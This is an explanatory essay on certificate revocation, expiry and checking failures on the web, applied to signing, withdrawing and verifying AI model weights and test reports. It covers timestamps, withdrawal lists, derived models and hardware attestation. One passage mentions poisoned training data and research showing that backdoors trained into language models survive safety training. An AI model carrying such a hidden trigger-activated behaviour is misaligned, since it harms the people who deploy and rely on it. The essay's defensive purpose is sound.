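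In 2024 Mozilla's data covered 903 million valid certificates and 8.7 million revoked ones. If the first filter wrongly matched one valid certificate in 100, the second would have to separate about 9 million valid certificates from the 8.7 million revoked ones, instead of sorting all 912 million.

The CAs' revocation lists total about 300 megabytes, but with CRLite's filters, Firefox users download an average of 300 kilobytes a day. Firefox checks the filters on the user's computer, so an attacker on the same network has no query to block. As CRLite came to handle about 80% of Firefox's revocation checks, the median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds. The filters update every 12 hours, so they may miss a very recent revocation. They also don't cover certificates that never entered the Certificate Transparency logs.

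Browsers have become much better at checking whether certificates have been revoked, but the improvement is uneven. In 2015 Liu and colleagues found that 8% of web certificates had been revoked, a share that Heartbleed had probably raised. Chrome then actively checked only extended validation certificates, and no mobile browser checked any. In the 2024 data about 1% of certificates were revoked. Firefox on desktop computers now checks nearly all certificates, and Mozilla Bugzilla describes extending this to Android, but most people use other browsers.

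CAs no longer have to offer OCSP. Ristić suggests that Let's Encrypt's plan to stop supporting it in 2025 may have pushed Mozilla to finish CRLite. Firefox 142 then stopped making OCSP queries for domain-validated certificates.

### Letting certificates expire sooner

A browser can tell that a certificate has expired by comparing the date in it with its own clock, without receiving any message. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum voted to cut the maximum certificate lifetime in stages from 398 days to 47. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records that 25 CAs and all four participating browser makers voted in favour, five CAs abstained, and none voted against. The ballot notes that checks become less reliable as they age, and argues that revocation works only if several parties act promptly, which they often don't.

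A shorter certificate lifetime reduces the time a thief can use a stolen key. Suppose a thief copies the key at a uniformly random moment in a certificate's L-day lifetime and no revocation reaches the victims. The certificate then has an average of L / 2 days left, and the chance that more than 30 days remain is 1 − 30 / L. DigiCert lists the dates of the four most recent and upcoming limits on certificate lifetime.

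| Certificates issued | Maximum lifetime | Average exposure after a theft | Chance that it exceeds 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 199 days | 92% |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 100 days | 85% |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 50 days | 70% |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 23.5 days | 36% |

These averages are a little too low. Most sites replace a certificate before it expires, so a thief who steals the key in current use tends to get a fairly new certificate. If every site renewed with a third of the lifetime left, the average exposure would be 2L / 3, or about 31 days for a 47-day certificate. Expiry limits the exposure only if the site also changes its key when it renews, because a stolen key works just as well with a new certificate for the same key.

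Short lifetimes don't stop fast attacks. The public learned of DigiNotar's false Google certificate 49 days after the intruder issued it, so a 47-day limit would hardly have helped. TWCA, a Taiwanese CA that abstained, objected that nobody could show users how much risk would remain at 100 days, and that sites that couldn't automate renewals might give up encryption. The Forum answers in part that CAs have always had to revoke some certificates within 24 hours, so site owners should already be able to replace them that quickly.

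Let's Encrypt is moving ahead of the schedule. Its *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* (2025) sets 2028 as the date for completing the cut to 45 days. The default lifetime will fall from 90 days to 64 in February 2027, and Newsroom America's *Let's Encrypt to Cut Certificate Lifetimes to 64 Days From February 2027* (2026) adds that customers can choose 45 or six days instead. A six-day certificate will usually expire before revoking it would do much good, and the industry's revocation deadlines exempt certificates that short.

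Frequent expiry also makes it easier to retire an old type of key. From 15 March 2027, Chrome plans to reject website certificates that depend on a CA key of a common type, P-256. Hurst (2026) estimates in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* that this affects about a quarter of unexpired certificates, but that nearly all of those will expire before the deadline. Most site owners will get a suitable replacement at their next renewal without noticing.

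### GoDaddy's 404,000 certificates

Every CA publishes a policy document that describes what its certificates contain. In October 2026 an outsider told GoDaddy, which also issues certificates under the name Starfield, that some of its certificates did not match its policy document. The mismatched fields identify the policy a certificate follows and link to its text. They have nothing to do with who controls a domain, and GoDaddy reported no stolen keys.

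In *GoDaddy*, a report on Mozilla Bugzilla, the company explains that the outsider had pointed to three types of certificate, which by its count covered only 2,178 certificates. The company stopped issuing, looked further and eventually found the same kind of mismatch in five more types, which brought the total to 404,607. About 98% of these were domain validated. GoDaddy corrected the document and resumed issuing, so the replacement certificates seem to have been nearly identical to the ones it had to revoke.

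Under the industry's rules, a CA should revoke such certificates within 24 hours and must do so within five days. On 14 October, GoDaddy began contacting customers, including governments, banks and health services. It then opened a separate report on Mozilla Bugzilla, also titled *GoDaddy*, about its delay. When the deadline passed at 23:45 UTC on 18 October, it had revoked 170,566 certificates, or 42%. By 05:29 the next morning it had revoked 227,422.

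GoDaddy first counted 404,607 affected certificates, which many news reports gave as the number revoked. The company corrected the count on Bugzilla on 22 October. *403 643 сертификата — в мусор* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian report on that update, puts the final list at 403,643 certificates. GoDaddy had revoked 378,067 of them, and the other 25,576 had already expired. *GoDaddy Revoking 404,607 TLS Certificates Following Compliance Failures* (Baran, 2026) cites a customer notice that dates the revocations to 21 October, three days after the deadline.

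Some customers had not installed their replacements by then. On 22 October, GBC's *Government websites inaccessible following error by website security company* (2026) warned people in Gibraltar that some government sites might be unreachable or show security warnings. Officials advised them not to click past a warning and to try again later. GoDaddy also had to remind customers that a new certificate in their account had no effect until their server presented it.

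### Why issuers put off revocation

GoDaddy was delayed by waiting for customers to replace their certificates, not by the work of revoking them. In about six hours after the deadline, it revoked nearly 57,000 certificates, or about 10,000 an hour. At that rate, it could have revoked all 404,607 in less than two days.

A CA that revokes on time can break its customers' websites that same day, and the customers know the CA is responsible. If it waits, visitors probably won't notice, especially when the certificate's fault is a wrong link. Browser makers can punish the CA for waiting, but that punishment is uncertain and may come years later. Delaying is therefore easier, even for a CA whose staff fully intend to follow the rules.

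Entrust had faced a similar choice in 2024. An employee drafting its policy document put a requirement under the wrong type of certificate, and Entrust corrected the text four days later. The company announced in Mozilla Bugzilla's *Entrust* that it would not revoke the certificates that had briefly broken its policy. GoDaddy may have had Entrust's removal later that year in mind when it chose to revoke everything.

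On its own, GoDaddy's case is a good argument for a looser rule, since people in Gibraltar had trouble reaching government services and nobody became safer. But if CAs could decide which revocations could wait, they would have a strong incentive to describe every fault as harmless. GoDaddy had also been slow in a case where the danger was real. In early 2025 a researcher, hanno, complained in *GoDaddy* that certificates were still valid days after their private keys had leaked from Fortinet network devices. The first 31 reports had gone to a GoDaddy mailbox that rejected attachments.

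A better compromise is to sort faults into categories in advance, set a deadline for each, and let someone other than the issuer settle disputes. A certificate with a leaked key might need to be withdrawn within hours, while one with a wrong link could be left to expire. Waiting for expiry will do little harm once certificates last 47 days.

### Withdrawing a key, a model or a claim

An issuer of model certificates may need to withdraw very different things. Suppose again that a developer called Example Lab signs its models with one key and its test reports with another.

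| Withdrawal | Possible reason | What users should reject | What they can still accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A signing key | A thief copied it | Signatures made after the theft | Signatures made before it |
| A model version | Someone had poisoned its training data | Files with that model's hash | Example Lab's other models |
| A single claim | The scoring program miscounted refusals | That test report | The model's files and its other reports |

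If Example Lab could withdraw only keys, it would have to disable every model it had signed to recall one. It would probably delay, much as GoDaddy did. Each model and each claim therefore needs its own identifier, such as a hash, so that the developer can withdraw one without withdrawing the others.

The withdrawal notice should also include a reason, chosen from a short fixed list. According to Mozilla, about half of web revocations include no reason, and the reasons CAs give often don't show how dangerous a certificate is. A hospital that receives a notice about a model needs to know whether to switch the model off tonight or correct a reference next month. For a clerical mistake, the issuer can publish a corrected certificate that points to the old one, instead of withdrawing the old one.

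Developers have little reason to withdraw a flattering test report, so the holder of the key that signed a report should not be the only one who can mark it as doubtful. An evaluator should be able to withdraw its own results without the developer's consent, and a hub should be able to add a warning after an outsider supplies good evidence.

### Copies that people have already downloaded

A browser checks a site's certificate every time it connects, so the owner of a revoked certificate gets complaints until they replace it. Model weights are ordinary files. Once someone has downloaded them, they can run them indefinitely, and most software never checks the signature again. The developer can delete the model from a hub but can't delete the copies people have already downloaded.

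In April 2024, a team at Microsoft released the model WizardLM-2 and removed it soon afterwards because they had forgotten to test it for toxic output. Users had already downloaded the weights and uploaded them elsewhere. A signed withdrawal notice would have let other hubs and company servers check whether the model had been withdrawn, though it would not have deleted the existing copies.

Sending everyone the full list of withdrawals is more practical for models than for websites. Suppose a hub holds a million models and withdraws 1% of them. A list of 10,000 hashes, at 32 bytes each, is 320 kilobytes, about as much as a Firefox user downloads for CRLite every day. Users can check their models against the list without revealing to the hub what they run.

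The notices still don't reach offline computers. Hospitals, factories and armed forces deliberately keep some machines offline, often the ones where a faulty model could do the most harm. Their staff can bring in the latest list of withdrawn certificates with other software updates. Each list should include its issue date and the date of the next list, both covered by the signature, so that staff can tell when their copy is out of date. Without those dates, someone could pass off a genuine list from last year as current, and it would omit every recent withdrawal.

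### Models derived from a withdrawn model

A notice that lists only the withdrawn model's hash will not match any fine-tuned or compressed version, so each version's certificate has to record the hash of the model it was made from. CoSAI's second level of maturity and the Atlas system both provide for this. A hub can then search its records for models derived directly or indirectly from the withdrawn one.

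The reason for the withdrawal should determine what happens to those descendants. If the original contained a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, the descendants may well have it too. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2024 that backdoors they deliberately trained into models survived later safety training. If a thief signed a doctored model, anything built from the doctored files is equally suspect.

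Withdrawing a test result has a narrower effect. A fine-tuned model should not have inherited its parent's score, but its publisher may have written "based on a model that passed test X", and anyone relying on that statement needs to know that the pass no longer stands. The notice should therefore reach every certificate that cites the withdrawn claim, even if the model itself is fine.

Automatically withdrawing the certificate of every descendant would often be too harsh. Suppose 200 people have fine-tuned a model and each of their versions has five compressed copies. One notice would then disable 1,200 models, and some of their publishers might already have removed the fault. The hub could instead mark the descendants "under review" and give their publishers 30 days to repeat the relevant test. If a publisher did nothing, the hub would withdraw the certificate. For a dangerous backdoor,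 the hub should block the descendants first and restore each one when it passes the test.

This depends on people recording the parent model. Anyone who leaves it out, through carelessness or to avoid a bad association, will not receive the notice. Hubs can find some models with unrecorded parents by comparing weights directly, since fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly. The comparison is less reliable for models merged from several parents or trained heavily.

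### Signatures from before a theft

When a thief copies a website's key, the owner can revoke the certificate and install a new one. A model's signature has to remain useful for years after signing, so revoking the key outright would also invalidate the signature on every genuine model signed with it.

Suppose Example Lab signs model A on 3 March and model B on 9 June. On 20 June it discovers that someone has copied its key. The lab can tell from its records that the key was still safe on 1 June, but it can't tell when the key was stolen. On 25 June the thief signs a doctored copy of model A and dates the signature 3 March.

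Users lose both genuine models if they reject everything signed with the key, but if they trust the date in the signature, they accept the forgery, just as browsers accepted WoSign's backdated certificates. So someone other than the signer has to provide proof of the signing time.

A timestamping service provides this. Immediately after signing model A, Example Lab sends the service a hash of the signature. The service adds the current time, signs the two together and returns the result, which Example Lab publishes with the model. The thief can request a timestamp too, but it will show 25 June. Users' software then applies a simple rule:

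accept the signature only if its timestamp is earlier than the cut-off.

The cut-off should be 1 June, the last date on which Example Lab knows the key was safe, rather than 20 June, when it discovered the theft. With that cut-off, Model A passes and the forgery fails. Model B is genuine but also fails, so Example Lab checks Model B's files against internal records and signs them again with a new key.

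Windows has long handled signed programs much the same way. An entry in a transparency log can also serve as the timestamp, and Sigstore's signatures already come with one. A developer who signs models without a log should request a separate timestamp for each signature, because nobody can supply one after the signing key is stolen. Using two independent timestamp services guards against one being hacked or dishonest.

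The stolen key must not be able to sign the withdrawal notice. Otherwise the thief could announce a later cut-off that would make the forgery pass as valid, or withdraw Example Lab's genuine models. Example Lab's offline root key is suitable for signing the notice.

A timestamp proves only that a signature existed by a certain time. If Example Lab ran a test in January and signed the report in June, the timestamp does not prove that the test was run in January.

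### How long each claim should last

On the web, one maximum lifetime covers every certificate because they all contain much the same claim. A model certificate that combines several claims should have a separate expiry date for each. The periods below are proposals, and some may prove wrong.

| Claim | Suggested lifetime | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| This developer published these files | No expiry, if an independent timestamp supports it | The fact doesn't change |
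| These inputs and steps produced the model | No expiry | The fact doesn't change, though someone may later discredit an input |
| The developer follows a certain process | One year | Staff and practices change |
| The model reached this score for general knowledge | One year | The questions may leak into training data, and newer tests may replace them |
| The model resisted these attacks | Three months | People keep finding new attacks |
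| This server is running this model | Minutes or hours | The provider can replace the model at any time |

Statements without an expiry date depend entirely on withdrawal notices, which many users will miss. A release key can still expire each year, because signatures timestamped before it expires remain valid. A statement about a running server can expire so quickly, like a six-day web certificate, that nobody needs to revoke it.

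The main objection to short lifetimes for test results is cost. Let's Encrypt can renew a web certificate automatically for almost nothing, but a serious attempt to break a model's safeguards may take skilled people several weeks. If one test costs C and its certificate lasts L years, the yearly bill is C / L and the average age of the current result is L / 2 years. The figures for a $50,000 test are as follows.

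| Retesting | Yearly cost | Average age of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Every year | $50,000 | 6 months |
| Every three months | $200,000 | 1.5 months |
| Every month | $600,000 | 0.5 months |

Testing quarterly instead of yearly makes the average result 4.5 months more recent and costs an extra $150,000 per model each year. Testing monthly instead of quarterly gains one more month and costs another $400,000. A developer with 20 models in use would pay $4 million a year for quarterly tests, which a large company could afford but a university could not. Perhaps nobody would pay to test a two-year-old open model, even if thousands of people still use it.

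An evaluator can cut costs by running automated attacks every three months and doing the expensive human testing only once a year, or when someone publishes a serious new attack. Large customers could share the cost of testing old open models they depend on. Some certificates will lapse anyway. A hub should still display a lapsed test result with its date, for example "last tested in March 2026", and leave the signature on the model's files valid.

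## Checking a model certificate before using the model

A withdrawal notice protects only people whose software checks for it. In October 2026 the main browsers stopped accepting eMudhra's guessable keys within three days of the first report. Other programs, often on the same computers, kept accepting them, some for more than a month.

### Software that kept accepting eMudhra's keys

Java programs were badly exposed. Laforge (2026) explains in *The eMudhra CA Compromise* that a Java installation comes with its own fixed list of roots, doesn't require certificates to be in a transparency log and, by default, doesn't check for revocation. Browser makers quickly sent out blocklists, but Java doesn't read them. The programmer Mark Struberg wrote a short test that connects to 12 websites whose certificates depend on the weak keys. An unpatched Java installation accepted all 12.

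Updating Java didn't fix every Java program. GraalVM's Native Image tool turns a Java program into a standalone file and copies in the current list of trusted root certificates. GraalVM's *eMudhra certificate compromise* warns that the program keeps this old list after Java is updated, so its developer has to rebuild it or start it with a replacement list.

On Apple's computers, whether a compromised certificate was refused depended on the program making the connection. According to Apple's *About the compromised eMudhra intermediate CAs*, Safari and Mail refused the certificates from 19 October, but curl and git could still accept them. Programmers use both tools to download files, and people also download models with git. Both tools read their root certificates from a separate file and ignore Apple's blocklist. *Apple's git still trusts the compromised eMudhra certificates* (2026) demonstrates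 the problem with a test server that poses as the code-sharing site GitHub. An affected Mac downloads code from the fake site without a warning.

Some users had deleted the roots from the file by hand, but a macOS update on 26 October restored them. *Compromised eMudhra certificates, an update* (Oakley, 2026) dates Apple's repair to 9 November for the three newest versions of macOS and 20 November for most older ones. Users of the oldest versions still have to edit the file themselves. *Aftermath of the eMudhra weak private keys, and macOS command-line tools* (2026) describes a special Windows update that Microsoft needed for devices that can't reach its certificate service.

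*eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* quotes Filippo Valsorda, who helps maintain the cryptography in the Go programming language, as expecting the cleanup to be "bigger than Heartbleed". He was thinking of household devices, forgotten servers and tools that ship their own copy of the root certificates. Sakshi Grover, an analyst at IDC, gives a similar warning in Slashdot's *As eMudhra Exits Cert Business, Users Face New PKI Trust Decisions* (2026). She adds that many organisations don't know where trust decisions are made outside their browsers and operating systems.

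Cloudflare's *4 real?* (2026) looked for attempts to exploit eight weak eMudhra keys. AiSeek's *Cloudflare logged about 22,000 TLS handshake attempts using eight weak eMudhra keys* (2026), a summary of that post, adds that someone issued a forged certificate less than an hour after the public report. The roughly 22,000 attempts took place over one week, and people testing their own software probably made many of them, so the figure is not a count of attacks.

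PKI Consortium (2013) described an attack in which a malicious Java program was signed with a certificate that its issuer had already revoked, and Java didn't check for revocation. In 2020 Certitude found that JarSigner, Java's tool for signing and verifying packages, didn't check either. Java signing is closer to model signing than website certificates are, because the signature covers a file that people download and run.

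### Checks that only appeared to work

Some software checks certificates incorrectly. In *The Most Dangerous Code in the World* (2012), Martin Georgiev and colleagues studied certificate checking outside browsers. They found serious faults in payment software, cloud tools and a banking app, most of which they blamed on confusing programming interfaces.

In one example, curl had a setting with three values. With 0, it didn't check the name in the certificate. With 1, it checked only that the certificate contained a name. With 2, it checked that the name matched the website. A programmer working on an Amazon payments library set the value to "true", which the computer treated as 1. The library would then accept a valid certificate for any website. It worked normally in ordinary use, so nobody had a reason to notice the mistake. Curl's developers later changed the setting to prevent this mistake.

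Sascha Fahl and colleagues examined 13,500 popular free Android apps in the same year. About 8% contained code that might accept false certificates. The researchers chose 100 apps to attack by hand and succeeded with 41, capturing information including bank and credit card details.

The counterpart for models is a tool that reports "signature valid" without checking who signed the model. A developer who tests the tool on a genuine model will see the right result. The mistake shows up only when someone tests it on a model it should reject.

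### What people read into a padlock

People make a similar mistake when they do the checking themselves. For years browsers showed a padlock beside the address of a site with a valid certificate. The padlock meant that the connection was encrypted and the certificate matched the address. PhishLabs, a security company, reported in 2018 that more than 80% of the people it polled thought the padlock meant a site was legitimate or safe. By then about half of phishing sites had a padlock.

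Extended validation certificates were supposed to help by putting a company's legal name in the address bar. In 2007 Collin Jackson and colleagues asked 27 people to tell real financial sites from fakes. Participants without training didn't notice the company name and did no better than those who never saw it. Participants who had read the browser's help page were more likely to accept both real and fake sites as genuine, so a little instruction may have made them overconfident. The study was small, but Google's later research on Chrome similarly suggested that people didn't behave more cautiously when the company name was missing.

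A company name can also be accurate but misleading. In 2017 the researcher Ian Carroll registered a company in Kentucky called "Stripe, Inc", the same name as the payments company, which is registered in another state. He then obtained an extended validation certificate for his company. The process took less than an hour and cost $177. Some browsers then displayed the company name beside his site's address.

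Chrome moved company names out of the address bar in 2019. It replaced the padlock with a neutral settings icon in 2023, after a Google study found that only 11% of participants understood precisely what the padlock meant.

### Six checks on downloaded weights

Suppose a hospital wants to run `examplelab/model-7b`, an open-weight model from Example Lab. Its staff first record which key Example Lab signs with, whether the lab logs its signatures, and where it publishes withdrawal notices. They then download the weights, a configuration file, a tokenizer, a signature file and a signed test report. After the download, the hospital's software should make six checks.

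1. Recompute the hashes. The software hashes every file and compares the results with the manifest. It should refuse the model if a hash differs, a listed file is missing or an unlisted file, such as an adapter, is present. The hospital can do all of this on its own computer, so a missing answer should block use.
2. Verify the signature on the manifest. Until this succeeds, the matching hashes prove very little, because anyone could have written the list. A missing signature should block use.
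3. Match the signer to the expected publisher. The software compares the signing key with the one that staff recorded. If they recorded none, it should stop until someone has found the right key on the developer's own website, not on the hub.
4. Check log inclusion. The proof comes with the signature, so the software can check it offline. If the publisher normally logs its signatures, a missing proof should block use. NVIDIA doesn't log its signatures, so for its models the software could require an independent timestamp instead.
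5. Check withdrawal status. The software looks for the model, the signing key and the test report in the latest signed list of withdrawals. A new model should wait if no recent list is available.
6. Apply local policy. The hospital may require a certain licence, a current test report or a named parent model. If a document that the policy requires is missing, the software should refuse the model.

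The exception in the fourth check has to come from the hospital's own records. If the software skipped the check whenever a proof was missing, a thief could leave the proof out.

The fifth check is the only one that always needs recent information from outside, so it will fail to get an answer more often than the others. Browsers accepted certificates without an answer because about one revocation query in 27 failed and users would not wait. A hospital installing a model has time to retry, and if failures were independent, three attempts in a row would all fail in about one of every 20,000 installations (27³). Outages can last for hours, so real failures would be more common, but delaying a new model by an hour does little harm.

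If nurses already rely on a model, switching it off because a list failed to arrive could be more dangerous than running it for another day. The software could keep it running, alert staff, and, once the last list is a week old, ask a named person to decide whether to stop it. A confirmed withdrawal because of a backdoor should still stop the model at once.

The files also have to stay the same after the check. If software hashes a file on disk and then reads it again to load the model, an intruder could swap the file in between. The research system Laminator avoids this by hashing files as it reads them into memory and then using that copy.

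### A working policy

*AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes a policy that enforces several of these rules on servers with no outside connection. The servers load a model only if it comes from an internal store, carries the operator's signature, and has a signed bill of materials that declares one of two permitted licences. In a test, the servers refused a model that had a valid signature from the trusted key, because its bill of materials declared a licence that was not permitted.

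Mikhalev tests the policy every day and after every change. The test uses one model that should pass and six that should each fail because of a particular rule. Checking the reason for each refusal matters because a broken policy that refused everything would also stop all six bad models. The eMudhra test sites served the same purpose for web software. Model hubs could publish a similar set of harmless models with deliberate faults, such as a bad hash or a withdrawn key, so that customers can test their own software.

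The hospital could make this easier by using a signature like the operator's in Mikhalev's design. One well-maintained computer could make all six checks and then sign the accepted models with the hospital's key. The other machines would only need to check that signature and the withdrawal list. The hospital would still need an inventory of every place where it loads models, including laptops and software packages that contain a copy of the weights. Without one, it would be in the same position as the organisations that Grover describes.

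### One model and four problems

The table follows four faulty downloads through the checks, assuming that the hospital's software works properly.

| Check | Stolen signing key | Wrong publisher | Expired test report | Unsigned fine-tuned copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fails against the original manifest |
| Signature | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fails, because the copy has none |
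| Expected signer | Pass | Fails | Pass | Not reached |
| Log | Pass if the thief logged it | Not reached | Pass | Not reached |
| Withdrawal | Fails once a notice is out | Not reached | Pass | Not reached |
| Local policy | May hold it as too recent | Not reached | Fails if the use requires a current report | Not reached |

In the first case, a thief signs a doctored copy with Example Lab's key on Monday morning and adds the signature to the log. Example Lab's monitor detects the unfamiliar entry that evening, and the lab publishes a withdrawal notice on Wednesday. The copy would pass the first five checks on Tuesday, but a hospital that downloads it on Thursday will refuse it.

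The hospital could close much of this gap by holding every new model until its signature had been in the log for seven days, by which time Example Lab would have issued its notice. This would delay every release by a week, including urgent corrections, but staff could waive the delay after confirming the release with Example Lab by telephone. The hospital should also compare its installed models with the withdrawal list every day, in case it accepted one before the notice came out.

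The second download comes from `example-lab`, a lookalike account whose owner has signed the files under that name. The hashes match and the signature is valid. The signature could also be in the log, and nobody would have had a reason to withdraw it. Only comparing the signing key with the recorded key reveals the problem.

In the third case, the files are genuine but the report on the model's resistance to attack expired three months ago. The hospital might refuse to use the model in a chatbot for patients but still allow staff to draft meeting notes with it. It shouldn't automatically switch off a running model on the expiry date, because the model is no more dangerous than it was the day before. Staff need a reminder a few weeks earlier so they can ask for a new test.

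The fourth download is a version that a volunteer has fine-tuned on medical notes. If the volunteer left Example Lab's signature file in the folder, the new weights don't match the hashes in it. If the volunteer removed the file, there is no signature to check. In either case, the hospital doesn't know who made the copy or how, but this doesn't suggest that the copy is harmful. The hospital could test the copy itself and sign it with its own key, but it shouldn't reuse Example Lab's test scores.

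### Checking a model on someone else's server

If the hospital uses the model through an online service, it has no files to hash. Hardware attestation lets a chip in the provider's server sign a statement about the software that the chip is running.

At the factory, the manufacturer gives each chip a secret from which the chip can derive a signing key, and certifies the matching public key. When the server starts, the chip loads the provider's serving program into a sealed area of memory and computes a hash of it, called a measurement. The program then loads and hashes the model's weights and creates a new pair of encryption keys.

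The hospital's software now sends the server a random number it has never used before. The chip signs a statement containing this number, the measurement, the weights' hash and the program's new public key. The statement also shows whether debugging was on. Debugging would let the operator look inside the sealed memory.

The hospital checks the signature and follows its chain to the manufacturer's root. It confirms that debugging was off and that the random number is the one it sent, so the statement can't be an old recording. It then compares both hashes with approved values. The weights' hash should match the signed manifest from Example Lab, and the hospital can then check the signer, the log, withdrawals and policy as it would for a downloaded model. Finally, it encrypts its prompt with the program's public key, so that another machine passing on a genuine statement couldn't read the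 prompt.

A missing or invalid statement should stop the hospital from sending confidential data. Trusting a valid statement still requires trusting the serving program, so somebody has to read the program's source code to confirm that it hashes the weights it uses and doesn't copy prompts elsewhere. If the model runs on a graphics processor, the hospital also needs evidence from that chip.

Many services offer no such statement. The customer can still ask the same 200 questions every week and look for changes. If the number of right answers fell from 170 to 150, chance alone probably wouldn't explain it. The provider may have replaced the model, compressed it or changed its instructions, and the customer would have to ask which.

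### What Laminator adds

A hash identifies a model but doesn't show whether it is any good. *LAMINATOR* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) uses sealed hardware to attest to a model's properties too. One program measures the make-up of a dataset, another trains the model, a third tests it and a fourth runs it for users. The hardware signs each result together with the hashes of the program's inputs and outputs.

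A customer such as a hospital can link these records because they contain the same hashes. The hospital could learn that an answer came from a particular model, that the model reached a certain score, and that its training data had a certain balance of men and women. The hospital's software also lists which claims it accepts from each program, so it would reject a test score from a program approved only for measuring datasets.

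The extra work is small for long tasks but can be large for single answers. Hashing and signing added at most 0.32% to training time and 0.35% to testing time. Attesting a single answer increased the response time by between about 40% and nearly 4,000% across the six models. The largest increase was for the smallest model, which took 0.75 milliseconds to answer, because attesting the answer added almost 30 milliseconds. Attesting a signing key once and using it for every answer reduced the range to between 17% and 117%.

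For a large language model that takes three seconds to answer, 30 milliseconds would be only 1%. Hashing would be the bigger problem, because Laminator hashed the model again for every answer, at roughly 600 megabytes a second. At that speed, hashing a 100-gigabyte model would take almost three minutes per answer, so a practical service would have to hash the weights once, when it loads them.

These results come from small models on ordinary processors. The largest had fewer than 15 million parameters, and training a language model with two million parameters took about two and a half days. The percentages also leave out the overhead of moving work into sealed memory, because the baseline was the same work already running there. Schnabl and colleagues found that overhead to be severe on their hardware. Duddu and colleagues expect newer graphics processors with sealed memory to help.

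An attestation can show that a certain program ran, but not that the program was correct. If the program for scoring fairness has a bug, the hardware will sign the wrong score.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

Sometimes the developer distrusts the server's operator. A hospital might want to run a closed model on its own computers to keep patients' records in the building, but the developer might fear that someone will copy the weights. The Weight Custody Manifest, a draft standard from the company OPAQUE, is meant for this situation.

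The developer delivers the weights in encrypted form. The developer and the organisation that will manage the key both sign the manifest, which identifies the weights and lists the serving programs that may unlock them. When the hospital's server starts, it requests permission from that organisation's key service. The service sends a random number, receives a hardware statement in reply, and compares the measurement in the statement with the manifest's list. If everything matches, the service encrypts the key so that only the program described in the statement can read it. The program must renew its permission regularly or stop and erase the key.

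This makes the check hard to forget, because the model won't run without the key. It also makes withdrawal more effective than it is for ordinary downloads, because the key service can stop renewing keys. But a temporary failure of the service could stop a model that staff need, so the hospital should agree on a grace period with the developer in advance.

The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, acknowledges that an approved measurement doesn't show that a program is safe. If the approved program has a function for exporting weights, the hardware will still protect that program.

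The public evidence is also thin. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the public demonstration uses made-up hardware statements and a placeholder key. Its 91 automated checks test the software's logic but leave out the cryptographic check on graphics processors. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on real NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware. A customer should repeat that test on its own machines.

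### When the operator can open the machine

In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers extracted attestation keys from the hardware. Someone who has such a key can produce a validly signed statement that a machine is running any program they choose, even if the machine has no sealed memory. Pogorelec notes that checking a signature can't show whether the key was authorised or had been extracted by an attacker.

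Hardware attestation is therefore better evidence against tampering by a remote intruder, or by an employee who can't enter the machine room, than against tampering by the company that owns the building. With a hosted model, that company may be the one the customer is trying to check. With the Weight Custody Manifest, the developer instead has to worry about a customer who keeps the server on its own premises.

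The danger grows if the checking software accepts any genuine chip from a manufacturer. An attacker then needs the key from only one such chip, much as a web attacker needs only one weak CA. A customer can reduce this risk by accepting only chips that an auditor has seen in the provider's data centre. The customer can also choose a service where one company supplies the model and another runs the servers, so that a fraud would probably need help from both. Even with these measures, the customer still needs a contract with an operator it has some reason to trust.

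### Labels that people won't misread

The history of the browser padlock is a good reason not to put a green tick or a shield on a signed model. The display should instead show who claimed what and when, as with logged test reports.

| Short label | What a reader may assume | Clearer wording |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | The model is safe | Files unchanged since Example Lab signed them on 3 March 2026 |
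| Verified | An expert has approved the model | Example Lab reported 12 failures in 300 requests. Nobody else has repeated the test |
| Attested | The service is trustworthy | The server's chip reported this model at 14:05 today |
| Not withdrawn | Nobody has found a fault | No withdrawal notice as of 06:00 today |

The page should show these lines separately, because in a single combined score, three good results about the files could hide a missing safety test. A fine-tuned copy should show its own maker's name more prominently than Example Lab's, or readers may credit the lab with work it never saw.

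Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt reported in 2013 that Chrome users clicked past about 70% of certificate warnings, while Firefox users clicked past 33%. The two browsers presented their warnings differently, and many of the warnings were probably false alarms. When a model certificate fails a check, a hospital's software shouldn't offer everybody a "continue anyway" button. The warning should say which check failed and who can approve an exception, for example: "Signed by example-lab, but this hospital expects Example Lab. Contact the model security team."
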